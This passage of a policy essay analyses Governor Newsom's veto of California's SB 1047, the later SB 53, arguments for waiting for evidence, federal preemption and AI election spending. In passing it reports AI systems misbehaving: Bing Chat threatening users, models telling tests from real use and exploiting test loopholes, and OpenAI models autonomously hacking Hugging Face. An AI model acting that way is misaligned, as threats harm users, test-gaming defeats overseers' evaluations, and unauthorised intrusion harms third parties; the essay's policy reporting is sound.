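The objection supports a veto mainly through its claim that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security. If the bill's only flaw had been that it covered too few models, signing it would still have given California more protection than before, and the Legislature could have added the rest later. But a partial law could be worse than none if it led voters and lawmakers to stop worrying about the models it left out.

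That could happen. Legislatures have limited time, and members who have just passed a hard-fought AI safety bill may not want another one the next year. But Newsom gave no evidence for it, and one of the bill's provisions extended to other models. It protected a covered developer's employees if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model".

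Legislators can also address this objection simply by stating the gap in the law. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A similar sentence in SB 1047 would have addressed much of Newsom's concern.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about false security, since that law has the same computation threshold and leaves out the same small models. The best defense of his consistency is that SB 53 is presented as a transparency law, and people are less likely to feel falsely secure about a law that mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks than about one meant to prevent catastrophes. But that defense implies that his worry in 2024 was as much about SB 1047's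 ambition as about its use of size.

### What the revenue test adds

The purpose of SB 53's revenue test, according to the law's findings, is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The test does not measure danger. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish or follow a safety framework, though it must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

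A startup could raise $2 billion from investors, spend $1.3 billion of it on the general model described above, and have no sales. SB 1047 would have applied to that startup in full. SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties, even though the startup's model is identical to the large company's. Revenue may reflect how many people use a company's models, and so how far a failure would spread, but a startup can train a dangerous model before it has customers.

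In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for a better-suited trigger, which would regulate frontier companies according to their own characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing. A spending test would include the well-funded startup. It would also let regulators examine everything a frontier company does, including its smaller models, instead of one model at a time. It would still miss a small laboratory that builds a single dangerous biology model.

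The Legislature considered broader coverage in SB 53 but dropped it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the computation threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Each change moved the bill further from Newsom's stated wish to reach smaller models and keep pace with the technology. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the experts Newsom had convened objected more strongly in their final report than in their draft to classifying companies solely by the computation they use in training.

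In November 2026, Newsom's administration moved closer to his original objection by recommending baseline standards that, according to the governor's summary, "all AI companies must follow". A law with that wording would be a real departure from size thresholds.

### What more time could have resolved

Waiting could have helped the state decide where to set the thresholds. In the spring of 2024 no public model was large enough to be covered, so nobody could check whether models trained with more than 10^26 operations were more dangerous than those trained with fewer. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated that a few models had crossed that threshold, which made a comparison possible.

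However, the veto did not speed up the adoption of a revised threshold. The vetoed bill would have produced a binding regulation by January 1, 2027, subject to its board's approval, while SB 53 will produce only advice to the Legislature by that date. The California Department of Technology took public comments for that advice until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

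More time might also show how much specialized biology models help someone trying to cause harm. That would be useful for setting a biology threshold, but the federal government had already set a provisional one in 2023. Waiting would not prevent a fixed threshold from becoming outdated.

The other parts of the objection do not depend on the date. No capability forecast will settle whether the law should hold developers responsible for what a general model can do, or the people who deploy it for what they do with it. The state could test for a false sense of security only after passing a law, for example by surveying what people believed it covered. Even in November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) listed which companies to cover among the design choices California makes as it begins to implement SB 53.

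## The case for waiting for more evidence

Newsom's veto message only sketched the argument that SB 1047 came too early. The bill's opponents had made it more fully that summer, though none of them made all of it. Their combined case was that nobody had shown that frontier models could cause mass casualties or had reliable tests for whether they could, so a legal duty to test would rest on guesswork. They warned that a mistaken law would be hard to undo and that California would lose research and companies in the meantime. They also argued that researchers were learning fast, so a legislature that waited a year or two could write a better law before anything terrible happened.

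Someone could accept this whole argument and still think AI is very dangerous. The last step matters most, because without it the others are only reasons to write a careful law. The bill's opponents in 2024 said the least about that step.

### Unproven risks

On August 15, 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group, which included Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as calling the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable risks such as misinformation and deepfakes. A week earlier, Lofgren had written alone to Wiener, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She saw "little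 scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models and asked the Legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration".

This was a fair description of 2024. But the bill targeted models that California State Assembly committee staff described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so there could be no record of harm from them either. Lofgren's footnote cites a February 2024 paper on openly released models. What those models had or hadn't done by then is weak evidence about much larger ones.

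The word "existential" also overstated the harms the bill covered, since a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage would have counted as a critical harm. The complaint about deepfakes is not really about timing, because a person who thinks they matter more than bioweapons would object to SB 1047 in any year. The Legislature was also addressing deepfakes in other bills.

On the day Lofgren wrote to Wiener, four professors wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks "remain uncertain" but thought them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most eminent researchers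 in the field, but they gave no probabilities, so a skeptic has little to check. They also argued that if the risks are really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have reason to mind, because an audit costs the same whether or not the risk is real.

They did make one forecast, that gutting the bill would look like a worse mistake "within a year", once more capable models were out. Later evidence partly supports them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned and Bengio chairs, describes several companies adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is well short of proof that the models would help, and it remains hard to tell how far the difficulty of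 getting materials still holds attackers back. Still, the test results were evidence of risk of a kind that Lofgren had found lacking, and they arrived within about fifteen months of the veto.

### Immature tests

Lofgren also objected that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standardized evaluation to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm, so the bill imposed "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science".

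On July 23, 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. Under the July text, the state could have sued a developer whose testing did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong.

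Anthropic thought prescriptive rules might suit an industry with known best practices, but its own safety framework, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting it and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. The company described such frameworks as "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices for a long time.

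Anthropic proposed holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead. Any developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to design and publish its own protocol. Before any harm, the state could act only if the developer failed to write or follow the protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if defects in its protocol had materially contributed to it.

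The company expected this to appeal to honest skeptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But most of the risk would fall on other people. Damages from a mass-casualty event could also exceed a developer's total assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would do the least to deter the worst harms.

In August, lawmakers took much of the advice in Anthropic's July letter and narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm and the state's power to issue binding requirements for auditors. Anyone who cites the July letter against the bill Newsom vetoed is therefore citing objections to an earlier text, and the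 Legislature had already met several of those objections.

On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the amendments in part but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They saw no basis in evidence for such a restrictive law "at this time".

That phrase suggests the basis might come later, but reliable tests came slowly, if at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release had become harder by early 2026, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Someone who had planned to legislate once the tests matured would still have been waiting. Wiener thought a legislature that insists on complete standards will never pass anything.

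### What a mistaken law would cost

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, Fei-Fei Li (2024) predicted that developers who could not foresee every use of their models would "act defensively". She thought a compulsory kill switch would devastate open-source software, and that universities, which depend on open models, would suffer most. She called legislation "critical" and offered to help Wiener write it, rather than asking the state to wait for evidence. Her op-ed supports the case for waiting only indirectly, by describing the harm a flawed law could do.

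Some of this argument rests on a misreading of the bill. Bengio (2024) pointed out nine days later, in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the duty's scope among the provisions opponents misdescribed. The worry about liability is harder to dismiss, because a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them.

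Bengio drew the opposite conclusion from that point, because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. If a much more capable model proved dangerous after its release, the evidence would come too late to help with that model.

Opponents also warned that companies would leave the state. Wiener called this a "tired argument" in Fortune (2024), because the bill would apply to any business serving Californians, wherever it was based. His reply addresses relocation, but not the possibility that companies would withhold products from California. Lofgren cited an example of a company withholding products from a market, Meta's decision that summer not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe.

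Most opponents did not offer even one example. Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI but did not estimate how many projects would suffer or how badly. If the state should have empirical support before acting on forecasts of catastrophe, it should also have some before acting on forecasts of economic damage.

The claim that a mistake in SB 1047 would be hard to undo is also weaker than it looks, because the bill would have been an ordinary statute that the Legislature could amend by majority vote with the governor's signature. Still, the law would have acquired defenders, such as auditors who wanted to keep the annual audit requirement, and Lofgren and Eshoo warned that the few large firms covered might influence the regulators to protect their own position.

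Anthropic's version of the argument holds even if lawmakers can easily repeal a bad law. In its August letter, the company said that one of the worst outcomes would be for people to associate regulation of catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules". A bad first law could then discredit the next one. This worry is speculative but serious, particularly for someone who eventually wants strong regulation.

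### Who should act

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on a different ground, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. This argument is about who should regulate, and it would apply even if the evidence of danger were overwhelming. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing protocols about chemical and biological weapons.

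In a statement welcoming the veto, Lofgren asked that any framework rest on "empirical data" and be federal (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). These requests are hard to reconcile if Congress is ready to act now, because evidence too thin to justify a state law is also too thin to justify a federal one.

The argument that AI rules should come from Congress rather than California becomes a case for waiting indefinitely if Congress does nothing. In August 2024, Bengio and Anthropic said they preferred federal rules but doubted Congress would produce them in time. OpenAI had pointed to several bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. That bill had not become law by February 2025, when *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) described it as merely a draft. Bloomberg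 Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a reminder, made days after the veto, that members of Congress had offered federal work as the alternative to SB 1047. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 because AI advances "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues make the most direct attack on the case for waiting. They accept that policy needs evidence, but object to demanding a high standard of evidence while the companies facing regulation control much of what outsiders can learn. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what went wrong, so researchers lost the chance to learn from a failure that hurt nobody.

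Companies may also avoid creating the evidence. The three researchers quote ordinary legal advice that warns engineers against putting a product's dangers in writing, because the document may surface in court. This is a problem for any system that relies on holding companies liable after harm occurs. Anthropic's proposal would have reduced the problem by making companies publish their protocols, but it would not have made them record every worrying test.

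The same paper warns against taking comfort from a clean record, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. A few years without an AI catastrophe are much stronger evidence against frequent disasters than against rare ones.

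Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less fair. They print three unlabeled quotations and invite readers to guess which come from the tobacco and climate debates and which from the AI debate. In the AI quotation, the members who wrote to Newsom doubt that "current evidence" justifies a precaution, but the quotation appears with its subject blanked out. Lofgren had used almost the same words in her own letter when discussing the risks of open models. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor such models and not restrict them for the time being. Her claim was narrower and better supported than the quotation suggests. Scientists also had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking killed people, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. Still, the history of tobacco does show how an industry can exploit a demand for proof.

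Both sides had relevant interests. According to Casper and colleagues, Li and four co-authors of a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose ties to for-profit companies. Fortune notes that Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's op-ed.

### The evidence dilemma and rules that produce evidence

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

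This dilemma differs from Collingridge's, which depends on a technology becoming harder to control as it spreads. This one arises even if a government could impose the same rules just as easily in five years, because harm might occur in the meantime. It does not favor either side in the dispute over SB 1047, and the 2026 assessment makes no policy recommendations.

A middle position emerged in 2025, that a legislature can act to gather evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom had convened, discussed the dilemma of whether to act or wait and described ways to generate evidence, including public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events.

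Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules give the state the information it lacks.

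"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen goals for process rules. SB 1047 would have served roughly half of them through its safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and other provisions. The bill's clearest substantive rule was its ban on unreasonably risky releases. If the distinction between process and substantive rules is sound, the lack of evidence was a reason to oppose that ban but to support much of the rest of the bill.

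Some opponents came close to this view. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the public reporting requirements as a way to learn about frontier systems and "their true risks", and they would have supported the whistleblower provisions. The 2024 article Li co-wrote called for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Much of the academic dispute is therefore about which duties commit the state heavily.

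Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the downside "practically negligible", but their example is registering a model with the government, which is a very light duty. Several of Anthropic's complaints in July were about process. It thought describing every test reproducibly before a months-long training run was impractical, and it wanted fifteen days to report an incident, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with it. A state can lock in a bad procedure as easily as a bad prohibition. The distinction between the two also blurs once a court can find a protocol inadequate, because the developer must then do more than write one.

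### When waiting is prudent

Waiting is prudent if useful evidence will emerge without a legal mandate and before serious harm occurs. Some evidence did emerge without a mandate. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 tested their models and disclosed the results before any California law required it, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. But the companies largely chose what to test and publish.

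Anthropic's August 2024 letter bears on the second condition because it gives rough dates for both the harm and the remedies. Anthropic thought serious misuse was possible in "as little as 1-3 years" and that prescriptive rules would make sense in perhaps two to three years. On those estimates, serious misuse could have begun as early as August 2025, but best practices would not have been settled enough for prescriptive rules until August 2026 at the earliest. Anthropic accepted that the science was immature, but it recommended a law that could adapt rather than waiting.

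The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

q × G > h × r × D

where q is the chance that the year brings evidence good enough to improve the law, and G is the value of the improvement, including the burdens of a bad law avoided. On the other side, h is the chance of a critical harm during the year, r is the share of that chance that the law would remove, and D is the damage.

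Nobody knows these numbers, but invented ones show what matters. Suppose the law would remove a quarter of the risk. If the chance of a $500 million cyberattack during a year's delay is 1 percent, the delay costs $1.25 million on average, which may be less than the cost of a few audits. If the chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion is 0.1 percent, the same delay costs $250 million on average. The result depends mostly on rare and enormous harms, and a year without incidents provides the least evidence about them.

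The state gains less by waiting if the Legislature can easily amend a law after passing it, because it can then make the same improvement later. Waiting is also less likely to produce useful evidence if developers keep their results to themselves. These considerations favor passing a narrow disclosure law without waiting, since it costs little if the risks prove small and makes the evidence more likely to appear. The choice between acting and waiting is much closer for SB 1047's audits and its bar on release, where an early mistake could have been expensive.

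## The case that waiting would lose leverage

The comparison between acting and waiting has so far assumed that California could pass much the same law a year later. That may be wrong. Leverage, a government's practical ability to impose duties on developers, takes legal power and enough votes, and also some way of making a developer comply. Delay could weaken it in at least four ways:

- AI companies grow richer and spend more on lobbying and elections.
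- Congress or the president takes the decision away from the states through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- Companies settle into their own safety practices, and lawmakers end up copying those instead of asking for more.
- Developers publish the weights of powerful models, and nobody can recall them.

A year could pass without any harm and still leave the state less able to act. To add this to the earlier inequality, let V be the law's value in later years, s the chance that a law signed now would still be in force then, and p the chance that a state that waited would have one in force. Waiting is worthwhile if

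p × q × G > h × r × D + (s − p) × V

The last term is the lost leverage. If V is $1 billion and waiting lowers the chance of having the law from 90 to 80 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, eighty times the cost of delay in the earlier cyberattack example. The term is negative if waiting makes a lasting law more likely. It is zero if whatever would block a later law would also have voided an earlier one, which matters for preemption.

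### What supporters argued in 2024

After the veto, the bill's supporters mostly talked about harm rather than lost leverage. Nathan Calvin, for instance, said the veto was a gamble, which would be a reason to hurry even if California could impose the same duties at any time.

Senator Scott Wiener came closer to an argument about leverage. In a statement from his office, he argued that voluntary commitments were weak and had nothing behind them, because developers faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and Congress was paralyzed. He wanted safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs", but he did not say what, other than the catastrophe, might take that opportunity away.

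Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, blamed its failure on "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". If the industry could stop a bill in 2024, leverage over the industry was already low then. Showing that it would be lower in 2026 would take a further argument.

The best-known warning about timing came a month after the veto, in Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*. The company wrote that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast" and urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by about April 2026. It gave two reasons. The best models had gone from solving 2 percent of a set of real coding problems in October 2023 to 49 percent a year later, and Anthropic thought this rapid progress had brought serious risks from cyberattacks and from biological and similar weapons substantially closer.

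Anthropic feared that delay would end in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". It therefore assumed that governments would still be able to act later, but would do so badly. It thought the time for calm lawmaking was limited, and because it doubted that Congress would act fast enough, it wanted the states as a backstop.

In a podcast interview a year later, Wiener said people now recognize that "maybe we should have done something about data privacy a long time ago", and he thought the same might be true of social media (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025, *Scaling Laws*). Yet his statement on the veto had cited data privacy as an area where California led the country. The state passed its main privacy law in 2018, when the companies it covered were already among the richest in the world. So late regulation is possible, although an earlier law might have been stronger.

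### Money

The industry's election spending grew after the veto. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC network for AI, started eleven months later, in August 2025. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network had around $100 million at launch, and it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

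This looks like what Olle feared, except that AI money soon went to the other side too. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later with significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

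Federal filings analyzed by Sledge show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026. They spent about 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The race is poor evidence that money buys weak regulation, because the network that wanted stronger rules spent more and lost, and the winner shared much of its concern.

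Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers Sledge interviewed attributed this to public anger over data centers and jobs. Stan puts total spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

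These results are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans generally had a bad year, so their defeats are not much evidence about the effect of AI money. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election spending into safe seats. Donors support candidates who will win anyway to gain their goodwill, which election results can't measure.

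Congressional races also affect California's legislature only indirectly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech lobbying weakened SB 53 in 2025, well before the super PACs' big spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August 2026 both camps were also putting money into state elections. The industry is certainly spending more than it did in 2024, but it is doubtful that it gets more for the money, at least in public contests.

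### Federal preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The moratorium would have largely blocked states and local governments from enforcing AI-specific rules. Later that year some lawmakers tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense authorization bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop the states before President Trump acted alone.

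On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, called for a review of those laws, and threatened some states' access to federal money, including broadband funds (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration still had to win in court or get states to back down. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a little over fourteen months earlier, responded the same day. He defended the state's authority to pass laws of that kind, along with California's existing AI laws and their safeguards against "the risks of catastrophic harms" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*).

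The order remained a threat to SB 53 through 2026, but the clearest court action concerned a different sort of law. In August the Justice Department filed in support of a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was then weighing an injunction. A ban on one harmful use raises different legal questions from SB 53's requirement that frontier developers publish their safety plans, so even a win for xAI might not show much about how SB 53 would fare in court.

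In November the department created another AI task force, which is easy to confuse with the one from the executive order. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes the new one's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serving as the department's main link to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose is to pursue misuse, so its creation doesn't show that the campaign against state laws had advanced.

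The administration's fullest plan for preemption is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March. One of them reads, "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Another would stop states from penalizing developers when third parties use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, make zoning decisions about data centers, and set rules for their own use of AI. If enacted, the recommendations would bar states from imposing most of SB 1047's duties, and probably SB 53's too. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, so the leverage that California lost would not pass to a new regulator in Washington.

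There is a real case for a single national standard, because a model's developer, computers and users may be in different states, and complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* presents uniformity as important for the economy and competition with China. But this argument supports a strict national standard as much as a light one.

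On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that proposed such an exchange. States could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, such a bargain could give government as a whole more leverage while leaving California with less. In its policy framework that month, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress first enacted a regime at least as strong as the toughest measures the company was proposing.

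By early December 2026, Congress had adopted neither plan. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

The threat of preemption is therefore real, but it strengthens the case against the veto less than supporters might hope. A federal ban on state rules for AI development would have displaced SB 1047 as surely as it would displace a law passed in 2027, so it lowers both s and p. Colorado's experience also fits poorly with the view that a state secures its position by legislating early. The state enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, the year of the veto. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law when a federal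 proposal singled it out in July 2026.

Early passage might still have helped if Congress had used SB 1047 as a model. Wiener hoped for something similar with SB 53, telling a Washington conference in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A stricter California law might have led to a stricter federal standard, but it might equally have brought on preemption sooner by giving opponents of state regulation more to complain about.

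### Company practice

Companies' own safety frameworks could help or hurt a later law. Anthropic called its framework a "prototype" for regulation and said a year of using it had shown that a company can follow such a policy and stay competitive. This made it harder for developers to argue that they could not meet a legal duty to have a framework. Frazier and colleagues quote Wiener as saying in October 2025 that the labs "all say that they have these policies". Legally requiring them to disclose the policies was then a fairly small step.

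Waiting may have made it harder to pass a law that demanded more than companies already did. Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and said that this approach "didn't fly", so SB 53 became mainly a transparency law. When he announced its main amendments in July 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", as quoted by MultiState. SB 53 also dropped the third-party audits. This is roughly what one would expect if industry practice had settled before the law arrived, since many companies already published safety frameworks but nobody had made them accept liability or outside auditors.

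But the veto is a simpler explanation than companies' habits, which may have had little influence. Newsom had rejected a bill with audits and a duty of care, and Wiener needed his signature on the next one. Wiener began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and added to them after the governor's experts had reported.

Letting practice develop also has some value. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic repeatedly found flaws in its own fixed lists of safety requirements. Rules that mattered little could take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its framework much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. Amodei has an interest in flexible rules, and the 95 percent figure seems to be an illustration,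 not a measurement. Still, this is a first-hand account of how early rules go wrong, from someone who wanted regulation.

### Published weights

The argument about model weights differs from the others because the loss is permanent. A legislature can win back votes, and Congress can repeal a preemption law, but nobody can withdraw every copy of a published model. SB 1047's shutdown duty did not extend to other people's copies, so the bill's protection against dangerous open models depended on its bar on unreasonably risky releases, and a law passed after a model's release cannot restore that protection for that model.

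However, the permanent loss covers only one model at a time. A state that misses one release can still regulate the next, and the missed release matters only if that model was dangerous. By outside estimates, only a few models had crossed SB 1047's computing threshold by October 2025, so the bill could have stopped very few open releases, if any, in its first nine months. That number would grow as more models crossed the threshold.

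In October 2024 Anthropic thought the law should depend on measured risk and treat open and closed models alike, except where publishing the weights creates its own danger, for example because anyone can fine-tune an open model on new data. On that view, the fear of losing control over weights supports testing the largest models before release and holding back those that fail. It gives much less support to annual audits or a new state board, which California could add later without losing much.

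### The window that reopened

Political conditions got worse for regulation after the veto. In the October 2025 podcast, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of Wiener's two interviewers, said that momentum had been with safety advocates for a while but had shifted away from them over the previous six to twelve months. Wiener agreed that the pendulum had swung back and forth "a little bit".

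By the middle of 2026 the political mood had swung again. Amodei wrote in June that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious risks to cybersecurity. He thought that this evidence, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash had together created a "unique window of opportunity" in which policymakers were unusually open to acting. He wrote this about two months after the eighteen-month period in his company's earlier warning had ended.

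He now wanted binding rules modeled on aviation safety. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. SB 1047 would have left that decision to a court.

Amodei's essay is the best evidence against the claim that waiting wasted leverage, because he wanted regulation and still thinks 2024 was too early for much of it. He writes that the risks were clear in outline then, but their exact form and the right tests for them were not, which gave him "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He concludes that transparency laws were the right policy at the time. But his company asked for somewhat more in its October 2024 post, where it warned that "transparency alone does not guarantee robust policies" and called for regulation that would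 also push companies toward better safety practices. According to Amodei, California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws by early 2026, so the states met about half of Anthropic's request before its deadline.

Anthropic is a large developer that can afford testing, and it funds one side of the election fight, so its views are limited evidence about the industry. However, Amodei writes that rival companies had come to accept positions Anthropic had held for years. Anthropic itself opposed the July 2024 text of SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53.

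In July 2026 legislators from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Two months later Newsom asked his agencies how to bring back several of the safeguards he had vetoed.

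Whether leverage fell after the veto depends on the measure. If leverage means what the Legislature was willing to pass, it fell in 2025, when lawmakers dropped audits and the duty of care, and began to recover in 2026. If it means what the governor was willing to sign, it never fell, since he signed no general safety duties for frontier developers in 2024, signed disclosure duties in 2025, and was asking for more in 2026. The second measure is probably fairer to Newsom, because lawmakers wrote SB 53 with his signature in mind. On either measure, much of the gain in 2026 so far consists of proposals. SB 1047's main duties would have applied from January 2025, so developers have spent nearly two years without several of them.

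### Whether anyone could have counted on it

Someone deciding in September 2024 could have guessed that demand for rules would grow. More capable models were likely to cause more alarming incidents, which tend to prompt calls for regulation. Anthropic's fear of knee-jerk laws rested on the same expectation.

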